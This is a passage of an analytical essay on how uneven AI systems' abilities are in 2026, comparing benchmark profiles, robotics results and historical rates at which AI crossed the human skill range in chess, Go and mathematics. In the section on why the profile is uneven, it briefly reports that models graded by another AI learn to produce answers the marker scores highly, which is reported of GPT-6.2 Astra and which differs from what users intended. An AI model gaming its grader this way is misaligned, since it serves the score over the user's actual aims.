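Putting more effort into the lagging skills may also not work, because skills that respond easily to money and attention are likely to reach human level early, and the last ones left will tend to be those that have not responded. GPT-4 scored zero for memory storage in 2023 and so did GPT-5 in 2025, while the average over all ten domains rose from 27 to 57 per cent. Directed effort probably shortens the time between the first and last skills reaching human level, but it is unlikely to make them all get there together.

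### Counting the skills

Whether AI is ahead on "most" axes depends on how one divides ability into axes. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics as one domain out of ten, and memory as three (working memory, long-term storage, and retrieval). One could instead combine the three kinds of memory and list arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus separately. Mathematics would then make up five of twelve axes instead of one of ten, and memory one of twelve instead of three of ten. An AI that was excellent at mathematics and poor at remembering would be ahead on a much larger share of the second list than of the first.

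Hendrycks and colleagues weight all domains equally to emphasize breadth, and acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. Genewein and colleagues start from a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving more weight to tasks with shorter descriptions. This measure avoids having to choose a list of tasks, but nobody can calculate it exactly, and it has no particular connection to what people care about.

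Counting the benchmarks on which an AI beats people may also overstate its range of skills. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks across 156 language models, found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and concluded that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, an AI that beats people on eight of the ten may be ahead at far fewer than eight separate skills.

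The list should also contain only human skills. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings with laser range-finding. Adding enough of these to the list could make any AI count as superhuman at most things. Grace's claim is interesting only if the list is based on what people can do and fixed in advance.

### When the claim holds

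Given such a list, the strong form of the claim is true if AI passes people at more than half of the skills well before the last one, and keeps improving substantially at those skills in the meantime.

Suppose the times at which AI reaches human level in different skills follow a bell curve, and the threshold is four years. For a list of ten skills, the claim is about as likely to be true as false when the standard deviation of those times is about three years. For a list of a hundred, a standard deviation of 1.6 years is enough. The condition is harder to meet if some skills have ceilings. If a third of them can't go much beyond human level, AI needs a substantial lead on more than three-quarters of the others to be superhuman at most skills.

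A four-year threshold may be too strict for skills at which AI is improving quickly. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so even a one-year lead could be substantial. But if AI gains only 1 per cent a year at some skill, a ten-year lead leaves it only about 10 per cent ahead.

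## How uneven the abilities of AI systems are in 2026

People who work with AI have thought for several years that its abilities are very uneven. The researcher Andrej Karpathy began calling this "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note on the history of the term. He probably took "jagged" from a 2023 paper that Ethan Mollick co-wrote, which described a "jagged technological frontier". These impressions don't show how AI's strengths and weaknesses compare with people's, so researchers have tried to measure them.

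### Ten domains of human intelligence

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues took the ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which groups mental abilities that tend to go together, based on more than a century of test results. They gave each domain 10 points out of 100 and split those points among narrower abilities.

Each narrow ability has a description of what a system must do, along with sample questions. To test long-term memory, someone might ask the system about the plot of a film they showed it the previous weekend. A person then judges whether the system can do that kind of task. A good result on an existing test counts as evidence but usually isn't enough to earn the points, partly because developers sometimes train their systems on very similar questions. The drawback of relying on a person's judgment is that two graders can give the same system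 different scores.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

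GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. In other domains, GPT-5 still failed some parts completely. It got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, and neither of the two for visual reasoning, such as working out which shape on a page is a rotated copy of another. It read, wrote and did sums quickly, but it was slow at tasks involving images, sound or a mouse pointer.

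Like the percentiles in DeepMind's framework, these scores can't measure how far AI is ahead of people. A system that can do school calculus gets the same mark in mathematics as one that solves problems no mathematician could. The ten domains also leave out physical skills.

Abilities that go together in people may not go together in AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) mentions a case in which researchers ranked language models by their results on human psychological tests, and the ranking did not match how the models behaved on corresponding tasks. For sexism and racism, the paper says, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Sexism isn't an ability, so this is only a warning, but it is a reason to trust a low score on a concrete task, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, more than the label on the domain.

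In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When those scores came out, AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* named visual processing and continual learning as the hardest remaining problems. For the systems of late 2026, readers have to piece together the profile of abilities from separate tests.

### Where AI is far ahead

Leading language models have vastly broader factual knowledge than any person, according to Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that these systems can also use more languages than any human.

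In mathematics, AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

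About 10,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The amount of work done in a week belongs on the list of axes, and AI has an enormous lead on it because it can be copied. Copying itself doesn't belong on the list, since it isn't a human skill.

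AI is also very fast at some less specialised work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 several difficult assignments. One was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works, annotated the poems with Auden's published views, and had other agents check its claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. He also had Fable write an original research paper, which took less than an hour of his own time. On a first read, he thought it was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

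Such help can be cheap. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, said that $20 a month now buys access to a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. That is far less than any expert charges, though the subscription price is not the cost of running the model.

Learning an unfamiliar task used to be a clear weakness of AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts players in simple games without telling them the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score divides the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players by the number the AI takes, and squares the result. An AI that needs ten times as many actions gets 1 per cent. When the test came out in March 2026, people had solved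 all 135 games and every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With different software around it, the model scored 99.9 per cent and took about half as many actions per level as the human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Scores are measured against a good player, so most people would probably score below 100 per cent too.

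### Where AI is still behind

Physical skill is the clearest remaining weakness. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, and Astra played a toy piano without mistakes. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

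Most adults could do these chores nearly every time with their own hands. They might do worse with the robot's three-fingered hands, so the fairest comparison would be with people operating the same robot.

Results also depend on how a model controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that already handles movement. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, a group called Robocurve had Astra use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded 5 times out of 10, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used about $164 of computing per attempt. With better software, it succeeded 10 times out of 10, in 4 minutes and for about $13. A person could do it in seconds, so AI's advantages in speed and cost do not yet extend to handling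 objects.

Robots with specialised software have different strengths and weaknesses. On a set of 42 simulated tasks, Astra did very well at those that needed some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, the best specialised models did well at inserting the tubes but struggled with the tasks that needed knowledge. A system that combined the two might be better than either. Specialised robots are also improving quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of tests said he had "wildly underestimated" what the robots could do. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots did both using only cameras.

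AI's weaknesses in office work are harder to define. Fable answered every criticism of its research paper with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper ran to 182 pages. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem with the course in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick could not always tell whether the problems came from Fable's poor taste or his own failure to say what he wanted.

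Mowshowitz had a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thought had very high intelligence but very low wisdom. It could solve extremely hard problems and still fail to work out what the user wanted. These are the impressions of two experienced users. Neither compared the AI with people given the same instructions, many of whom would also have produced a dull website on their first attempt.

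Reliability on long tasks is easier to measure. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent a step, it would finish a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. People do better than this formula implies because they can notice mistakes and recover.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares the length of task that a system completes 80 per cent of the time with the length it completes half the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, the ratio of the first length to the second is about 0.3. It is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and 0.04 for people. So if a person and a model both complete one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, the model's success rate falls to half at about five hours and the person's at about 25.

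That ratio has hardly changed since GPT-4, although the length of tasks that models complete half the time has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Mineault and colleagues infer that models have improved by making fewer errors at each step, not by getting better at recovering from them. AI could still reach human level without being good at recovery, because a system that makes few enough errors can work longer than a person before failing.

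### Why the profile is uneven

One explanation, promoted by Karpathy, is that training works best where a computer can check the answers, because reinforcement learning can then run through thousands of attempts without a person marking them. Software can check a mathematical proof or run a program, but it can't reliably tell whether a website about poetry is joyless.

This kind of training also lets a model go beyond human examples, because it can succeed without doing what a person would have done. That fits with AI's large leads in mathematics and suggests that those leads could keep growing.

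Training on checkable answers may also make the profile of abilities more uneven. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests this effect but did not test for it. If the method is extended to less checkable work by having another AI do the marking, a model may learn to produce answers that the marker scores highly. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at this, and that the result often differs from what the user intended.

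Robots struggle even with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as putting a dish in the rack, which a camera can confirm. Checkable answers therefore can't fully explain why AI systems are better at some tasks than others. Robots are also difficult to train because each attempt takes time and may break something, and because they keep encountering new conditions in the real world. Fauna Robotics, for example, taught a robot to walk on almost any surface, but it then tripped on a thick textured carpet.

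Mineault and colleagues look instead at what is missing from the training data. Language models learn mostly from text and images made by people, which record the results of thinking much better than the thinking itself. People rarely write down how they noticed that a plan was failing and decided to try something else. Mineault and colleagues call such abilities "cognitive dark matter" because people must have them, although they leave few traces. Their examples include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence.

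Mineault and colleagues illustrate the problem with an app for practising three chess endgames. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces but most often set up positions that break the rules of chess. Anthropic's coding agent kept making this mistake even though the program included a chess library that could have checked the positions. To fill such gaps, the researchers want developers to train models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken commentary and brain activity.

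Mineault and colleagues have mostly indirect evidence that scarce data causes the weaknesses. They found that the largest collections of brain recordings cover vision and language, which AI already does well, but AI did not learn these abilities from brain recordings. The ARC-AGI-3 results also count somewhat against their explanation. Learning an unfamiliar game without instructions seems to require switching strategies, and AI improved at it enormously within six months. More training of the existing kind may therefore supply some of the missing abilities, and Mineault and colleagues agree that it has already partly done so.

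### Scores that rise together

AI systems' abilities look less uneven in benchmark scores. Systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and in Epoch AI's data, scores correlate almost as strongly between different kinds of benchmarks as within the same kind. The common factor that Epoch AI found accounts for about half the variation in scores.

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons for this. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so raising it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, but customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

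Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world, in which skills improve largely because developers work on each of them. Anthropic concentrated on making its models good at coding as agents, and without similar effort on advanced mathematics, the models did not become exceptional at it. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if all skills improved together. In a contingent world, a skill that is hard to train could lag for a long time.

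High correlations don't rule out a very uneven profile, as the vocabulary and map-reading example showed. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on a set of basic mental capabilities and found that scores varied more between capabilities than between model families.

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of older language models for as many ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. The models' results correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a test of general creativity, but the better models were also more uneven, producing many ideas on some questions and very few on others. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since the weakest models produced few ideas on any question and had little room to vary.

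### Whether AGI has already arrived

With abilities this uneven, people can agree about what AI does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. Some of the best evidence for his view came from ARC-AGI-3, where a general-purpose system learned new tasks with fewer actions than capable people needed. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the results a meaningful step change.

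However, ARC Prize did not accept them as proof of AGI. According to Live Science, the organisers pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, are closed and predictable. Critics also objected that the 99.9 per cent score depended on a layer of software that rival developers could not use.

That layer matters because people can build their own solutions into the software around a model. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent with handmade software on a game it knew, and zero on an unfamiliar one. But people use notes and tools too, and Astra's 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software was still a large improvement.

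In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) considered the model impressive but denied that it was AGI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models and a co-author of the ten-domain definition, expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Like Karpathy, he expected the model to perform best where answers can be verified. The complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra two months later fit this prediction fairly well, while its success at new kinds of puzzles counts in favor of Brockman's view.

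Mollick's view of Fable 5.2 falls between the two. He thought it was "almost" AGI, which he defined as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. That definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

People mainly disagree about whether great strengths can make up for weaknesses. If they can, Brockman's claim is reasonable, since AI now exceeds the best people at some of the hardest things they do. Under the all-skills standard, his claim is false, because the same systems can't load a dishwasher. Even if that standard excluded physical skills, AI would have to judge its own work as well as people do, and Mollick's experience suggests that it doesn't yet.

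### Whether the gaps are closing

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index to track how uneven a system's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They limit each result to between −3 and 3 so that one extraordinary strength doesn't dominate the index, which is the standard deviation of these results across all tasks. A model with the same result on every task gets zero, however far above or below the human average it is.

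In an example with only two tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an unevenness index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both, by 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91.

Some of that fall in jaggedness comes from the choice of tests. The mathematics contest has 15 questions and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14.25, so even a perfect score would have put it only 2.5 standard deviations above people. The puzzles left more room for improvement, so further progress on these two tests would mostly look like falling jaggedness, even if the model were improving fastest at mathematics.

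AI's weakest skills are nevertheless catching up with people. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of domains with a score of zero fell from four to one, and in 2026 AI went from scoring almost nothing at unfamiliar games to beating good human players. It is much less clear that these skills are catching up with AI's strongest ones. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 in mathematics at the level of an educated adult, and three years later AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Over the same period, robot control improved from a much lower starting point and is still below human level. AI is therefore approaching human level in its weakest skills while its lead in others grows, as Grace's claim requires.

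If physical skills are on the list, precise handling of objects will probably be among the last to reach human level. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement and is too large to run on board a robot. But specialised robots learned to insert keys surprisingly quickly, which is a reason not to be too confident in this prediction.

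On a list of purely mental skills, the most likely candidates are lasting learning from experience and judgement about what is worth doing, including in research. AI can partly make up for poor memory by keeping notes, as Astra did in ARC Prize's standard test. Judgement has no such obvious substitute, and it is also hard to train because people often don't agree on how to tell good judgement from bad. For the same reason, they may not agree on when AI has matched them at it.

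## How long AI takes to pass through the range of human skill

How far ahead AI gets at a skill depends on how fast it improves once it is near human level. The range of human skill, from a beginner to the best person alive, is a convenient unit for measuring that lead. If AI takes 50 years to cover the range and then keeps improving at the same rate, a ten-year lead equals a fifth of the range. If AI takes two years, a ten-year lead equals five times the range.

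### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew a long line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end. The village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, and they differ far less in design from each other than either does from a chimpanzee. People see the gap between the two as the whole scale because they deal only with other people.

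The essay is about distances between minds. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered what it might imply about dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argued that the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. Grace imagined a yard full of rocket cars of the same design, some of which can barely move. A mechanic can fix a car slowed by a broken fuel tank in an afternoon, because nearly all the work of designing a fast car has already been done. An inventor whose own car has just reached the same crawling speed may have two centuries of work left. People may likewise differ in intelligence largely because of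 harmful mutations, which damage a good design. Grace's extreme case was a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person long ago, but that was no sign that it would soon surpass living people.

Her argument removes a reason to expect a fast crossing, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. Measurements of how much people differ don't settle the speed either. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. A commenter in the online discussion *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler that suggests a much narrower range, with the best and worst of a thousand people often differing by a factor of only two or three on abilities with a natural scale.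 Even a tenfold range is only a little over three doublings, which could take AI a year or several decades.

### Chess, Go, StarCraft and photographs

In 2020 AI Impacts tried to measure directly how long AI took to pass through the range of human skill at some tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a machine first matched a beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best people they could find data on.

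| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any human, 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20 years |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

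AI Impacts also looked at English draughts, which took over 30 years.

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, on which a beginner scores about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The starting date of 1957 is uncertain, because it comes from a book that rates a program from that year at around 800 without giving a source. The end date of 2006 is firmer, because the program Rybka was rated 2902 that year, while the top human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall.

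Chess programs gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, or 43 a year. They kept improving at about the same rate after they overtook people. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. At that pace, a ten-year lead is smaller than the gap between an average player and a professional.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found that programs were better than beginners by 1987, but she could not tell when they first became so. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, so programs took at least thirty years to get from beginner level to the top of the human range. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

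The StarCraft figure is the least reliable. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The professional who lost to DeepMind's AlphaStar in 2018 had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the end point is below the best human. The starting date is also for the original StarCraft, while the 2018 match used StarCraft II. How well AlphaStar compares with people depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human can.

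AI usually took decades to cross the human range, but on ImageNet it took only a few years. The task is to name a photograph's category in five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its untrained level on five people, including some AI Impacts staff, who got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. The AI system AlexNet reached 84.7 per cent in 2012. The trained level comes from one person who had practised on the categories and got 94.9 per cent, which AI passed in 2015.

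### Which beginner?

How long AI takes to pass through the range of human skill depends heavily on where the range starts. If chess programs had improved at a constant 43 rating points a year, they would have needed 49 years to reach the top human level from a beginner's level, 33 years from an average player's and 16 years from a professional's.

Go is a more extreme case. As Slate Star Codex points out, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Progress to that level looks slow when measured from beginner play, more than 30 years earlier, but very fast when measured from the level of the weakest professional.

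The measured time also depends on how "superhuman" is defined. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts' question, counted a system as a beginner at ImageNet when it made about twice as many errors as a person, and as superhuman when it made half as many. By those definitions, AI went from beginner to superhuman in four years, from 2013 to 2017. The project also found that AI took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable at limit poker.

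AI Impacts' choice of tasks may also make AI look slow. A commenter on Slate Star Codex observed that people compare themselves with computers only where both have a chance, so nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, for example. If machines went from useless to unbeatable at a task within a year or two, there would be few contests to record. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, acknowledged that AI had sometimes crossed the human range in years instead of decades, but thought the clearest examples were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. ImageNet, which she did not mention, fits that description fairly well.

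### Speeds since 2025

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). When Tier 4, the most difficult part, came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 per cent (QbitAI, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", September 2026). GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6 per cent, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems.

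Those scores come from two versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. If it was impossible to score on any of those 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62 per cent on the old version. Some of the rise may come from these changes, but they can't account for most of it.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to many of its problems and solutions, including 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. This probably matters little to the overall picture, because a model that missed only one problem must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had not seen, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent.

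More importantly, Tier 4 covers only the top of the human range. Most people would score zero, and Epoch AI's pages give no human score for it. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares humans with AI on the main, easier set of problems. About 40 outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, spent four and a half hours on 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22 per cent, which beat the average team, but it solved fewer problems than the teams did between them. So AI was already better at mathematics than nearly everyone when Tier 4 appeared. Its rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 in 14 months is therefore more comparable to AlphaGo's last six months than to the whole history of computer Go.

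AI took roughly five years to pass through the whole range of human skill, about a tenth of the time it took in chess. Language models could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021, and by September 2026 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming dull to seeming brilliant, though he put the time at less than 7 per cent of the field's 75-year history, or about five years.

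AI may have learned to play unfamiliar games even faster. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months, though the improvement looks larger than it was because the scoring squares efficiency. For a model that did equally well on every level, a score of 1 per cent would mean it was a tenth as efficient as the human baseline, and 62.7 per cent would mean 79 per cent as efficient. That is an eightfold gain in efficiency, still very large for six months.

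METR's time horizons cover more practical work, mostly in software. In the roughly three years since GPT-4, the horizon of leading models has doubled about eight times, to 16 hours. Every (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR published an early result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert about four hours.

Whether such a model has passed human level depends on the length of the task. The person in the example from Mineault and colleagues completes one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and 25-hour tasks half the time. A model that completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and 16-hour tasks half the time is better than this person at an afternoon's work but worse at work that takes several days. At the recent pace, models would match the person on 25-hour tasks in only about three more months. According to Epoch AI's *9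 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, METR can no longer check whether that pace has held, because its measure has saturated.

### General models and the trouble with tests

These crossings are much faster than those in chess and Go, but it is hard to tell whether this is because the models are general. Grace suggested one way that generality could speed up a crossing. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled, so they would need 35 to 70 doublings to cover the human range. She estimated very roughly that a human brain would gain 300 points from a doubling in size, so seven doublings would cover the same range.

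Her estimate starts from the standard deviation of brain size, which is about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so doubling brain size would go with an increase of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She equated that with around 300 chess rating points. She called each of the correlations problematic, and a correlation between people does not show what would happen if one brain grew. But if general AI benefits from extra computing power as much as her estimate suggests, it could pass through the human range several times faster than chess programs did.

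The ImageNet results suggest that generality is not the only reason AI has started to cross the human range faster. The systems that crossed it in three years could only label photographs. AI research as a whole may be moving faster than it did when people were writing the early chess programs. Grace also argued that general ability need not rise quickly even if AI has many skills, because each may pass through the human range at a different time. This still holds if each skill takes two years to cross the range instead of forty, as long as the crossings are spread over a much longer period.

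A test can exaggerate the speed of progress if its questions are all about equally hard, because a small improvement may turn nearly every failure into a success. A rough check is to treat each FrontierMath problem as a chess opponent of fixed strength. A player who goes from winning 5 per cent of games against an opponent to 97.6 per cent has gained about 1,150 Elo points, which took chess programs about 27 years at their average rate. Points in chess and mathematics are not equivalent, but the comparison suggests that AI's gain on Tier 4 was large as well as fast.

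The choice of what to test is a bigger source of exaggeration. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham writes that reasoning tests usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can finish in several hours. AI developers can also train their models most easily on tasks like these, so the tests tend to measure the skills at which AI improves fastest, and they leave out others, such as loading a dishwasher, at which it has improved slowly.

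Good benchmark scores do not always carry over to the workplace. According to Every, leading models had reached about 85 per cent on GDPval, which compares their performance with people's on real economic tasks. Yet people in the AI industry kept saying that they had more work than ever. This is only an impression, and they may have more work because AI lets them start more projects. In mathematics, though, practice has changed quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

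### Slightly better than a person

In its 2018 review, AI Impacts considered the argument that AI's usefulness might jump at human level even if nothing special happens to its abilities there. People do most of the world's skilled work, so a machine not quite good enough to compete with them may be worth little, while a slightly better one could be worth a great deal. This would also explain why AI might cause a jump when other technologies do not, since technologies rarely overtake anything as widespread and important as people.

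AI Impacts replied that people differ too much in skill for "competing with humans" to be a single level. At the average rate of progress, a chess program that has just matched the average player would need another 33 years to beat everyone. Jobs also combine different tasks, and a machine may be better than a person at some and worse at others. There could still be a threshold if an employer had to choose either the person or the machine for the whole job.

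AI Impacts judged the argument weak but said it would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some ability that matters almost everywhere. The recent crossings show that AI can cover the range quickly, which has a similar effect whether or not the range is narrow. If workers' skills are spread evenly across the range and AI takes 49 years to cross it, AI overtakes about 2 per cent of workers a year. If it takes two years, it overtakes about 4 per cent a month. Real workers cluster around the average, so AI would overtake those in the middle even faster.

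The differences between people are therefore a weaker reply than they were in 2018, at least for skills at which AI now improves as fast as it has in mathematics. The differences between tasks remain as good a reply, because they do not depend on how quickly AI masters any one task. A job that combines calculation with handling objects would still need a person to handle the objects, however good AI became at calculation.

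The threshold should be sharpest where only the best performer gets the reward. Mathematicians usually get credit for a theorem only if they prove it first. If many people are working on a problem, a small gain in speed that put an AI ahead of the best of them would take it from rarely solving the problem first to usually doing so.

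## How steady progress can produce a sudden jump in performance

Uneven skills can cause a sudden jump in performance when a job needs many skills, but not on their own. The weakest skill can keep AI out of the job while the others go on improving. When the weakest skill becomes good enough, AI can apply years of progress in the others to the job all at once.

An entry threshold is a minimum standard that a technology must meet in one respect before anyone can use it for some purpose, however good it is in other respects. For self-driving cars, it might be safety in one rare and difficult traffic situation. Until the cars can handle that situation, their ability to notice bicycles doesn't protect cyclists, unless someone fits the same detectors to cars with human drivers. A graph of how well the best drivers on the road notice bicycles would therefore stay at human level for years and then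 jump when self-driving cars came into use, even if the detectors had improved steadily.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the clearest historical case. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and passenger liners had gradually become faster for about eighty years. Planes first flew in 1903, but only for hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing is about 1,600 miles.

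John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in June 1919 in a modified bomber, after the *Daily Mail* offered a large prize. They took about 16 hours and flew roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts their speed at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend. The trend in passenger speed jumped by the same amount, since any craft that could carry a person across could also carry a weapon.

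Planes had gained speed gradually. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, which is about what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Planes became much faster over the next 16 years, but they could not set an Atlantic record until they had the range to cross.

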